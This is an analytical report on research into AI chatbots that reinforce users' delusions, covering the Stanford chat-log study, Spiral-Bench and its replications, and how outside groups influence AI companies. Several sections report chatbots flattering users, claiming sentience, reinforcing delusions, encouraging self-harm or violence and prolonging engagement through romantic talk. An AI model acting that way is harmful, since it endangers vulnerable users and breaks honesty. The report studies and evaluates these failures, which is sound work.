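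In *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Patriquin (2025) reports that Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week. Both figures can be right if the larger one is a later total. In both accounts, about ten people replied in the first week, and six of the replies described a hospitalisation or a death. Brisson had written only to people who had already posted about AI delusions, so this alarming share does not show how common such harm is among chatbot users in general.

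The group had documented more than 240 cases by late November 2025, shortly before 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers about "delusional outputs". It had about 15 employees and volunteers, and Brisson and a colleague had put in $65,000 of their savings. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré) reports that Brisson spoke of 350 submitted cases in March 2026. *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026) reported the same month that the group had helped 357 people. The last two figures count different things, and neither is a count of verified cases.

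Human Line wants to force AI companies to change their products, and it puts people in touch with lawyers and journalists. Its first employee, Allan Brooks, is a Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. He sued OpenAI in November 2025. The group therefore had a stake in the results of the log analysis, so it matters that other people did it.

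Fourteen researchers led by Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, studied the chat logs of 19 participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). According to Patriquin, Human Line had referred 12 of the participants. The researchers also ran their own survey, in which volunteers could upload their chats. A university ethics board approved the study. With the contributors' consent, Human Line had identifiers removed from its logs before the researchers saw them. This protected privacy but also kept facts such as age from the researchers, and only four of the 19 participants gave any demographic details.

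Relatives supplied some of the logs. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so not everyone in the study could consent.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many to label by hand. The team read samples and drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, then cut them to 28. The codes include a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, the team counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

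To test the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Half were messages the model had marked as matches, and half were random. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of the messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure.

Some codes were very weak despite these averages. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, the kappa between model and humans was 0.08, barely better than chance. Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. The other codes were not fully checked, so their percentages are approximate.

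By this method, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violent thoughts in 16.7% of cases and encouraged them in 33.3%.

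The paper contradicts itself on several figures. One passage gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence, probably because someone confused it with the 16.7% in which they discouraged it. The paper also gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot as 19 in one place and 15 in another, and the share of flattering chatbot messages as both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%". These discrepancies remain in a version that thanks three anonymous reviewers. According to teloslab's *Controlled Evaluation Confirms What Stanford Observed in the Wild*, the paper appears at the 2026 FAccT conference.

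News coverage added errors. Patriquin opened by claiming that chatbots showed signs of delusion in nearly half of their conversations, but the researchers had counted messages, including the users' own. Dupré wrote that claims of sentience appeared in all 19 participants' chats, but they appeared in all but one, according to the paper's results section. An adviser citing the study should take the figures from its results and check them against its charts.

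### What nineteen people can't show

Because it is a collection of cases, the study can't show how common AI delusions are. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusion, so every log they included was certain to contain some. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. NPR, whose story Michigan Public carried, could not verify the estimate, and some of those people would be ill whether or not they used a chatbot.

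The study also had no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter contented users just as often. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these 19 people and can't be used to distinguish delusional chats from others. Participants averaged about 20,600 messages each, and a few heavy users could strongly influence any percentage calculated across all messages. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model known for flattery that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

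The study can't establish cause either. After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore told Patriquin that chatbots seem to have "discovered the strategy" of talking about feelings to keep people engaged. That is possible, but users who were already attached to a chatbot would also talk to it for longer and invite more affection. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the chatbot's behaviour, which would be hard to run without putting people at risk.

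Even with these limits, the study shows that chatbots don't always steer people in crisis towards help. Other researchers can also use its tested set of codes and its list of the ones that don't work well.

### Research built on long chats about consciousness

Some independent researchers study AI consciousness by talking to one chatbot for weeks. In the Stanford logs, claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Whether the claims prolonged the conversations or longer conversations led to more claims, a long transcript is likely to contain more of them than a short one. The number of claims is therefore poor evidence about what is happening inside the model.

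One participant asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot wrote that the text had caused "emergent behavior". The participant had carried the character from one chat to the next, so its appearance in several new chats was not a replication, though it can look like one. Starting a new chat with memory off doesn't prevent this if the researcher pastes in text from an earlier chat.

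The study codes every claim of sentience as a misrepresentation, an assumption it doesn't test, so it isn't evidence against AI consciousness. It also recommends that general-purpose chatbots stop making such claims. That might protect vulnerable users, but a chatbot trained to deny sentience would do so whether or not the denial was true, so its answers would be of little use to consciousness researchers.

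Researchers also need to protect themselves. They can limit the length of sessions and ask someone who has never used the chatbot to read the transcripts as they accumulate. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he checked ChatGPT's claims with Google's Gemini and eventually got the response that they were impossible. Checking with a second model is easy but not dependable, since Human Line's members have had disturbing experiences with Gemini and Claude too.

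### Spiral-Bench and its simulated user

Paech, an independent researcher in Australia, released *Spiral-Bench* in August 2025. He describes a test that uses three models. Kimi K2 plays a suggestible user, the second model is the chatbot under test, and GPT-5 judges the transcript. There are 30 scripted openings, on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and AI consciousness, and each conversation runs for 20 turns. Kimi K2 has instructions to trust the chatbot and follow it into delusion but not to lead the way. GPT-5 looks for four protective behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and five risky ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. It rates each instance from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

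The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that GPT-5 came top in the first results with 87 points and DeepSeek-R1 last with 22.4. GPT-5 was also the judge, so a reader could reasonably suspect it of favouring itself.

In another early result, Claude 4 Sonnet scored below GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes* records that this surprised Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at OpenAI. Paech replied that Sonnet "goes hard on woo narratives". But Sonnet did very well when Tim Hua ran a separate test with nine other simulated users in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). His project took ten days, and a full run cost about $100 in computing.

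Hua suspected that Sonnet did well because his characters were visibly in distress, often after a divorce or the loss of a job, while Paech's were curious people with strange ideas. He tried using the same model as Paech to simulate the user, which seemed to make no difference. He also entered some messages from both tests on Claude's website, where only Paech's led the chatbot astray. These were quick checks, but they suggest that a model can be careful with someone who seems ill and careless with someone who seems eccentric, a difference that a single safety ranking would hide.

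### The Princeton rebuild

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, with Paech as a co-author, reran part of Spiral-Bench in October 2025. They used 14 of Paech's 30 openings to test GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the developer interface, as he had done, and the public chat product. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the chat product, student assistants copied every message across by hand. Two of the assistants graded each reply, giving 2,240 human gradings, and GPT-5 graded the replies as well.

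The table gives the human graders' average scores per turn. A reply can contain several instances of a behaviour, each worth 1 to 3 points.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, chat product | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, chat product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
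| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Through the developer interface, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for negative behaviour as it did in the chat product, and it hardly ever suggested help. Only OpenAI knows exactly how the two differ. For GPT-5, the difference in these scores is well within the margin of error.

The graders often disagreed. The two humans' scores had a correlation of 0.41 behaviour by behaviour, and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. They agreed fairly well on referrals to help (0.68), but poorly on flattery (0.21) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). Each human agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. This could happen if the students marked inconsistently and GPT-5 marked consistently, but that wouldn't mean GPT-5's scores were correct.

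Kirgis and colleagues say that GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, but their figure of 0.78 doesn't quite support this. One strong instance counts as 3 points, so there may have been far fewer instances than turns.

Averages can also hide when a behaviour occurs. In the chat product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals came mostly near the start and then tapered off, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation became more worrying. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 accepted this without question.

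The most serious problem for anyone quoting a score is that GPT-5's results changed over time. In August, the GPT-5 endpoint, the address developers use to reach the model, showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October it showed the reverse. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to have caused the difference. OpenAI says the endpoint points to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the company could replace the model without changing the endpoint's name.

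The August result also seems to conflict with GPT-5's first place that month. The 87 points most likely belonged to a different version, since OpenAI sold another GPT-5 endpoint for programming and business use. A citation of "GPT-5" alone could therefore refer to one of the safest models on the list or to one that behaved badly.

### Which findings held

The finding that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o has held up best. Human graders confirmed it in the chat product that people use, which answers the concern that the result came only from GPT-5, as judge, scoring its own responses higher. Hua, who designed his test without looking at Paech's code, also found GPT-5 a notable improvement. The finding that GPT-4o reinforced delusions held up too, though the original set-up exaggerated how badly it behaved in the chat product.

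Much of Spiral-Bench remains unconfirmed. The Princeton team tested only two models, so its results don't show where Claude or DeepSeek should rank. It also dropped one of Paech's nine behaviours, claims of consciousness, so its study can't be used to support Spiral-Bench scores for that behaviour. Because the team kept Paech's openings and simulated user, it did not test whether real people talk like that.

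Spiral-Bench is useful for comparing two exact model versions in the same week with the same settings, especially if someone reads the transcripts. It is unsafe to use an old score as evidence about a current product, or a score from the developer interface as evidence about an app. Small differences in scores for flattery or harmful advice mean little when two people disagree about how to rate the same reply. Above all, a parent or regulator can't use the score to estimate the rate of harm or how many users will become deluded.

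Other academics have reused the design. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) adapts the 20-turn conversations so that chatbots also state what they assume about the user. This reuse is evidence of influence, but it doesn't validate the original scores.

### Replacing the simulated user with real chats

The Stanford group used its logs again in an August 2026 follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The group took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, 12,591 messages in all, and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply at each point. An AI judge then checked these replies for 16 of the behaviours coded in the first study. *DelusionEval* notes that earlier tests, including Spiral-Bench, had relied on simulated chats.

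Chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, but that comparison overstates the improvement. The researchers had chosen these passages because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so by chance alone even the same model should do better on a second try. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. GPT-5.4 is still much better than that, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1%) and one version of Grok 4.20 (70.0%) are worse. Newer or larger models in the same family were not always safer.

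Longer conversation histories made some behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Tests of 20 turns, including Spiral-Bench, may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are in much longer conversations.

DelusionEval has weaknesses too. It puts a new model into a conversation that an older model had already led astray, and the new model might never have reached that point by itself. Its judge was GPT-5.1, but the agreement figures it quotes, a kappa of 0.566 and 77.9% accuracy, match those the first study reported for Gemini, so they aren't evidence that GPT-5.1 judges equally well. Its 18 users also come from the same collection of logs as the first study's 19, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about users.

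The paper says in one place that its data are available and in another that they are not. Stanford's *DelusionEval* dataset page offers 725 passages to people who accept its conditions. The paper describes 677, counting some passages more than once because they were used for more than one behaviour. Anyone who reruns the test should state which set they used.

### What each side contributed

| | Human Line and Stanford | Spiral-Bench and Princeton |
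|---|---|---|
| Outsiders supplied | Contact with harmed users, and most of the participants | The openings, simulated user, scoring rules and free code |
| Institutions added | Ethics approval, 28 codes, and human checks of the AI labels | Human graders, and tests in the chat product |
| Outsiders' credit | Thanks in the acknowledgements | Co-authorship for Paech |
| Main weakness left | Self-selected participants and no comparison group | The same artificial user |

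Human Line's contribution would have been harder to replace than Spiral-Bench. Hua built a rough alternative to that test in ten days, but a university can't quickly win the trust of people who are ashamed of what happened to them. The Stanford group recruited some participants itself, but most came through Human Line. Human Line's founder and Brooks were thanked but not listed as authors, and requests for the DelusionEval data go to Stanford. Paech had a finished test with his name on it, which probably made his contribution easier to recognise. Other support groups could agree on credit and control of the data before they introduce anyone to a researcher.

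The institutions contributed labour and checking, which took time. Paech published within weeks of the first wave of news stories about delusions in summer 2025. The Princeton paper appeared in April 2026, six months after its tests, and the endpoint it examined had already changed once in two months. A policy adviser may have to treat the quick result as a warning and wait for the slower one before relying on a number.

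The people behind the two cases also overlap. Paech co-authored the first Stanford study, and Zeynep Tufekci, a co-author of the Princeton paper, was planning research with Human Line in 2025. This overlap isn't improper, but a reader who finds several papers in agreement should check how many separate groups and datasets are behind them.

### Whether AI companies used either project

No AI company appears to have published a Spiral-Bench score or named the Human Line Project as a reason for changing a product. McLaughlin's question shows that someone at OpenAI had seen the results, but not that OpenAI acted on them. OpenAI and Google helped fund both Stanford studies with money or computing credits, but this is not evidence that either company used the findings. OpenAI did not respond when Patriquin asked about the first study.

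The nearest example involves other tests from Paech's EQ-Bench site, which also hosts Spiral-Bench. When xAI announced Grok 4.1, it reported results on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, and on a creative writing test, and said it was working with their author or authors to add the results to the leaderboard. Grok 4.1 led on emotional intelligence, but xAI's own safety document showed the model's sycophancy rate rising from 0.07 to between 0.19 and 0.23, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Spiral-Bench would have been more relevant to that problem than the two tests xAI reported.

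Anthropic built its own test of "delusional sycophancy" and ran it on 16 models, using AI-generated scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). The test came four months after Paech's and covered a similar subject, but lawsuits and news stories had drawn attention to the same problem, so the timing alone can't show that he influenced it.

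## How AI companies use outside work, and how to verify it

xAI's use of Sam Paech's tests is on record, while the case that he influenced Anthropic's sycophancy test rests only on timing and a similar subject. Groups that claim to have influenced a company often have only the weaker kind of evidence.

Uptake means documented use of a work by a company or public body. It has five levels, and each needs its own evidence.

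| Level | What the company did | Evidence needed | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Someone there opened the work | A comment from an employee that refers to its contents | Download counts, or an email that got no reply |
| Cited | It named the work in a document of its own | The passage, which may be critical | A company document on the same subject |
| Consulted | It asked the authors for their views | A named credit, or written confirmation | The authors' own account of a meeting |
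| Adopted | It changed a document, product or rule because of the work | The versions before and after, plus a credit or other link to the work | A later document that resembles the work |
| Shown to have changed behaviour | Its models or staff act differently because of the change | Measurements before and after, and a comparison group without the change | New wording in a policy |

A company can skip levels. It may adopt an idea without citing anyone, or consult many people and change nothing, so proof of one level is weak evidence of the next.

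The top level needs a comparison group because AI models change for many reasons. If a chatbot gives better answers to people in crisis after a charity's report, the improvement may have come from a model the company was about to release anyway. Changes in a similar chatbot whose maker the charity didn't criticise give some idea of what would have happened without the report.

New wording in a company's rules doesn't prove new behaviour either. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that the models don't yet fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text or teach something OpenAI didn't intend. OpenAI has released tests that measure the gap, and newer models score better on them, though the company acknowledges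 that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### Why resemblance proves little

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. The following evening, about 15 people who work on AI safety met to discuss it, and one of them posted their recommendations as *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*. They wanted Anthropic to explain how it trains Claude's character, give more examples of hard cases, and consider whether other companies' models might also have moral status.

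In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the document, Anthropic said it aimed to release more material on training, evaluation and transparency. The group made its recommendation after that. If Anthropic now publishes a detailed account of its character training, the group could point out that it had asked for exactly this, but the account would also fulfil the company's earlier promise.

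A rough calculation shows how little the match is worth. Say an outsider starts with a 10% belief that Anthropic's staff acted on the post. If they did, the chance of a detailed account appearing is 80%. If they didn't, it is still 40%, because of the promise. Once the account appears, the outsider's belief should rise to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 18%.

An unusual detail would be much stronger evidence. In *Claude's Constitution*, a critique of the constitution published in April 2026, the rabbi Mois Navon suggested grading Claude's known faults from "annoying" to "lethal" and containing the lethal ones along the lines of ASIL-D, the strictest grade in a safety standard for cars. Few people would think of applying that standard to a chatbot's character. If the chance of the idea appearing in a later constitution were 30% with Navon's influence and 1% without it, the same 10%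 initial belief in influence would rise to 77%. All these percentages are invented, but an honest claimant should be able to say roughly how likely the change was without their work.

The number of suggestions matters too. If a critic makes 50 suggestions and each has a 10% chance of happening anyway, an average of five will match what the company does, even if the critic influenced no one. Readers should therefore also ask to see the suggestions the company didn't adopt.

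### When the company sets the question

Companies sometimes ask the public for input. Their use of this input is easier to trace because they have a reason to publicise what they did with it, but they also decide what to ask.

In 2023, Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, 2023). Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own using Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements drew broad agreement, though Polis found two distinct groups of opinion. Anthropic's researchers condensed the results into 75 principles and published them with those that overlapped with Claude's existing constitution in bold, so anyone can see what the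 public added.

The researchers then trained two similar models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social categories in a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. The comparison makes this unusually good evidence that public input changed a model's behaviour, but the model was an experiment, not a product. For the models it sold, Anthropic credited the exercise with one new principle, on respect for disability rights, which it added to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. The 2026 constitution replaced the list of separate principles with long explanations, so outsiders can no longer easily trace that principle.

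OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to compare public opinion with a company's rules, in this case OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what a chatbot should do, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices.

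OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Nobody asked people whether they agree with OpenAI's rules, so the 80% figure isn't the share who do. OpenAI's list of limitations refers to pairwise preferences, which suggests that OpenAI compared replies two at a time. If so, random ranking would agree with people half the time, and 80% agreement amounts to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6.

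OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training included human preference data, so the model might agree with people regardless of the Spec's rules. Researchers could test this by giving it no Spec, or one with some rules reversed, and checking whether agreement falls. OpenAI has released the participants' answers, so an independent group could run this test on another model.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the edits. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

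OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work, and refused others on principle or because they weren't feasible. They were less likely to change rules with higher authority in the Spec. OpenAI was cautious about effects that participants couldn't see in single replies. For example, a rule allowing more political content might let someone run targeted persuasion on a huge scale, and participants who judged erotica hadn't been asked to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. These concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI didn't ask the participants afterward whether they shared them, or whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

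This counts as adoption, though the evidence is the company's own statement. OpenAI credited the survey and said the changes would appear in the next release of the Spec, which came out in September 2025. Anyone can compare that release with the previous one, from April, but some differences may have other causes, since OpenAI also revises the Spec for new products, safety policies and problems that its own staff notice. OpenAI also hasn't shown that the survey's changes altered how ChatGPT behaves, because it hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without them.

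Participants in both exercises were consulted, in the sense of Arnstein's ladder, but had no vote on the outcome. They also couldn't raise subjects outside the question, such as whether a company should retire a model people rely on. Surveying more people doesn't solve these problems. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. That finding is useful, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic acted on it until the company names a decision that the answers changed.

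### Expert comment on Claude's constitution

People who advise companies privately may have more influence than survey participants, but their influence is harder to trace. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks "external reviewers" on its opening page without naming them there. The acknowledgements at the end list fifteen outside contributors, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new constitution*. Two of them are Catholic clergy: Father Brendan McGuire, a pastor in California with a degree in computer science, and Bishop Paul Tighe, who has a background in moral theology.

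These credits show that Anthropic consulted fifteen people, but not what each of them suggested or whether the authors accepted it. Sources also describe their role differently. Willison writes that the contributors helped review the document, while Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026) credits McGuire with contributing to the drafting. A drafter may have written several paragraphs, while a reviewer may have corrected only one. Only the drafts and the reviewers' comments on them could show which happened.

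Anthropic also said it hoped that an outside community would come to criticise documents like this one. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues at the Integrity Institute, an independent organisation, responded with *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*. They objected to treating an AI system as something close to a person, and recommended that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the UN Guiding Principles. A public invitation doesn't prove that anyone at the company read the replies. Navon's case is stronger, because he writes that Anthropic asked him for feedback.

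Navon also made his critique easy to trace. He dated it, labelled it version 1.0, numbered his points and tied each one to a page of the January text. He proposed exact replacements for some sentences. For example, he wanted Claude to care "about humanity" where the text had "about the world".

No revised constitution seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so it is too early to say which critics succeeded. The preface posted that month on the web page of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still had both sentences Navon had commented on there. It didn't include the grading of faults he had asked for, or a definition of the "human-like qualities" that Anthropic wants to encourage. When a new version appears, a reader can compare it with the January text and Navon's list, mark each request as met or unmet, and check whether other critics asked for the same thing.

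Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met with the company in late March 2026. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told reporters that the exercise had struck her as sincere. She may well be right, but even sincere consultation may not change what a company does.

*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation that led to an experiment. The participants discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool that it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before taking a consequential action. When the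 researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests.

This comes close to the top of the scale, because Anthropic names the conversation as the source of the idea and measured a change in behaviour. But it didn't name the scholars or publish the figures, and it hasn't said that the tool is in any product. It is still working out how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. A third version of the tool that returned a neutral message, such as the time of day, would help separate the two. If Claude behaved just as well with that version, the scholars' idea about conscience would explain less of the improvement.

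Several of these advisers hold university posts, and the company chose whom to invite, so they aren't outsiders in the usual sense. A volunteer group without contacts at Anthropic has only the public route, so it needs to publish comments that other people can check later.

### Gender Shades and its comparison group

Outside researchers can publicly audit a company's product without being invited to. The best-known example in AI ethics is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted the pictures by gender and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of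 darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit hadn't named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
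| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their average error for darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, while Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, averaged 26.9% in 2018. If the whole industry had improved at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have had much lower error rates.

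Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens this comparison. They might have started with much higher error rates and improved just as much as the named companies. To match the named companies' improvement of 22.5 points, their average error in 2017 would have had to be about 49%, and guessing between two answers is wrong about 50% of the time. So the named companies improved more, unless Amazon and Kairos had been selling software that was little better than guessing for these women.

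That still doesn't prove the audit caused the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the companies at random, five is a small sample, and Microsoft or IBM may already have been working on a new version. The companies also knew what kind of faces the auditors would use and could have concentrated on improving results for those. Even so, few claims that outside work changed a company's products are this well supported. The auditors used the same photographs both times and could compare companies from the first audit with companies that weren't in it.

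Both studies had institutional support. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when the first study came out, and Raji was a student at the University of Toronto. Neither study is grassroots research, but a volunteer group could copy the method, because the photographs were of public figures and the products were open to any paying customer. A group planning an audit should also test some companies that it doesn't intend to name at first, so that it has the starting figures that Raji and Buolamwini lacked.

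### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also pressure a company without doing research. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-4o was the model used in most of the chats that the Stanford team studied for signs of delusion. Users protested the removal at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others described losing a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so that month.

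The link between the protest and the decision is clear because OpenAI attributed the reversal to users' feedback. Several other models that OpenAI withdrew on the same day serve as a rough comparison group. When OpenAI restored some of them, it put them behind an optional setting, but it returned GPT-4o to the main menu for subscribers.

The campaign had less success the following year. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite new protests and petitions. Users got about two weeks' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and so could not choose the model. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several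 hundred thousand people.

OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The evidence for this goes beyond timing. Altman announced in October 2025 that a coming version would behave more like what people had enjoyed in GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 arrived in November with a warmer tone. Outsiders can confirm the promise and the change in tone, but not how much the campaign contributed compared with OpenAI's own data on what keeps subscribers.

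The users could cancel their subscriptions, which gave them leverage that most research groups lack. Their success in August shows that paying customers can get a company to act quickly, but it doesn't show that keeping the model was right. People harmed by chatbots, including members of the Human Line Project, had good reason to want it withdrawn. A policy adviser should therefore treat a successful campaign as evidence of pressure and look elsewhere for evidence about the model's effects.

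### Text that reaches models without anyone's decision

A group's work can also affect chatbots even if no one at the company has heard of it. Companies train models on collections of public text, which may include the group's preprints and blog posts. Many chatbots search the web while answering a question and summarise the pages they find.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how easily this can happen by inventing an eye disease. Nature reported this in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026). She called it "bixonimania" and attributed it to blue light from screens. She described it in two blog posts in March 2024, then in two preprints in late April and early May. The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake: their lead author didn't exist, the acknowledgements thanked someone at Starfleet Academy,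 and the text included a statement that the paper was made up.

Chatbots repeated the invention anyway. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and the search service Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000. Some chatbots brought it up when users asked only about symptoms. Human authors also failed to notice and cited one of the preprints in a journal article, which the journal retracted in 2026 after Nature asked about it.

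Copilot's answer dates from mid-April 2024, before the first preprint, so it must have come from the blog posts, and the academic format can't have been necessary. The invented word probably helped a lot, because a chatbot that searched for it would find only Osmanovic Thunström's text, whereas a paper on "AI ethics" competes with millions of other pages. So her experiment doesn't show that chatbots would repeat a volunteer group's paper on a common subject, let alone that the paper would change how they behave.

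*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues, tested the effect on behaviour separately. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI system could act well or badly, and counted how often each model chose the bad action. The model trained on ordinary data did so 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with added artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly, 31% with most discussion of AI removed, and 9% with added documents about AI systems behaving well.

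The effects shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers gave the models the further training that turns them into assistants. This suggests that what people write about AI can influence what AI systems do. But the models were small by current standards, and choosing an action in a written scenario is easier than behaving well during real work when there is an incentive to misbehave.

The amount of text matters even more for anyone hoping to influence a model with one paper. The added documents made up about 1% of roughly 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A 10,000-word paper has about 13,000 tokens, so the researchers added the equivalent of nearly 400,000 such papers. They also wrote the text specifically for the experiment, with AI systems facing choices like those in the tests. AI companies can do the same on a larger scale. Anthropic has Claude write training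 data based on its constitution, including example conversations and material that explains the document. That data would easily outweigh a single preprint that disagreed with the constitution.

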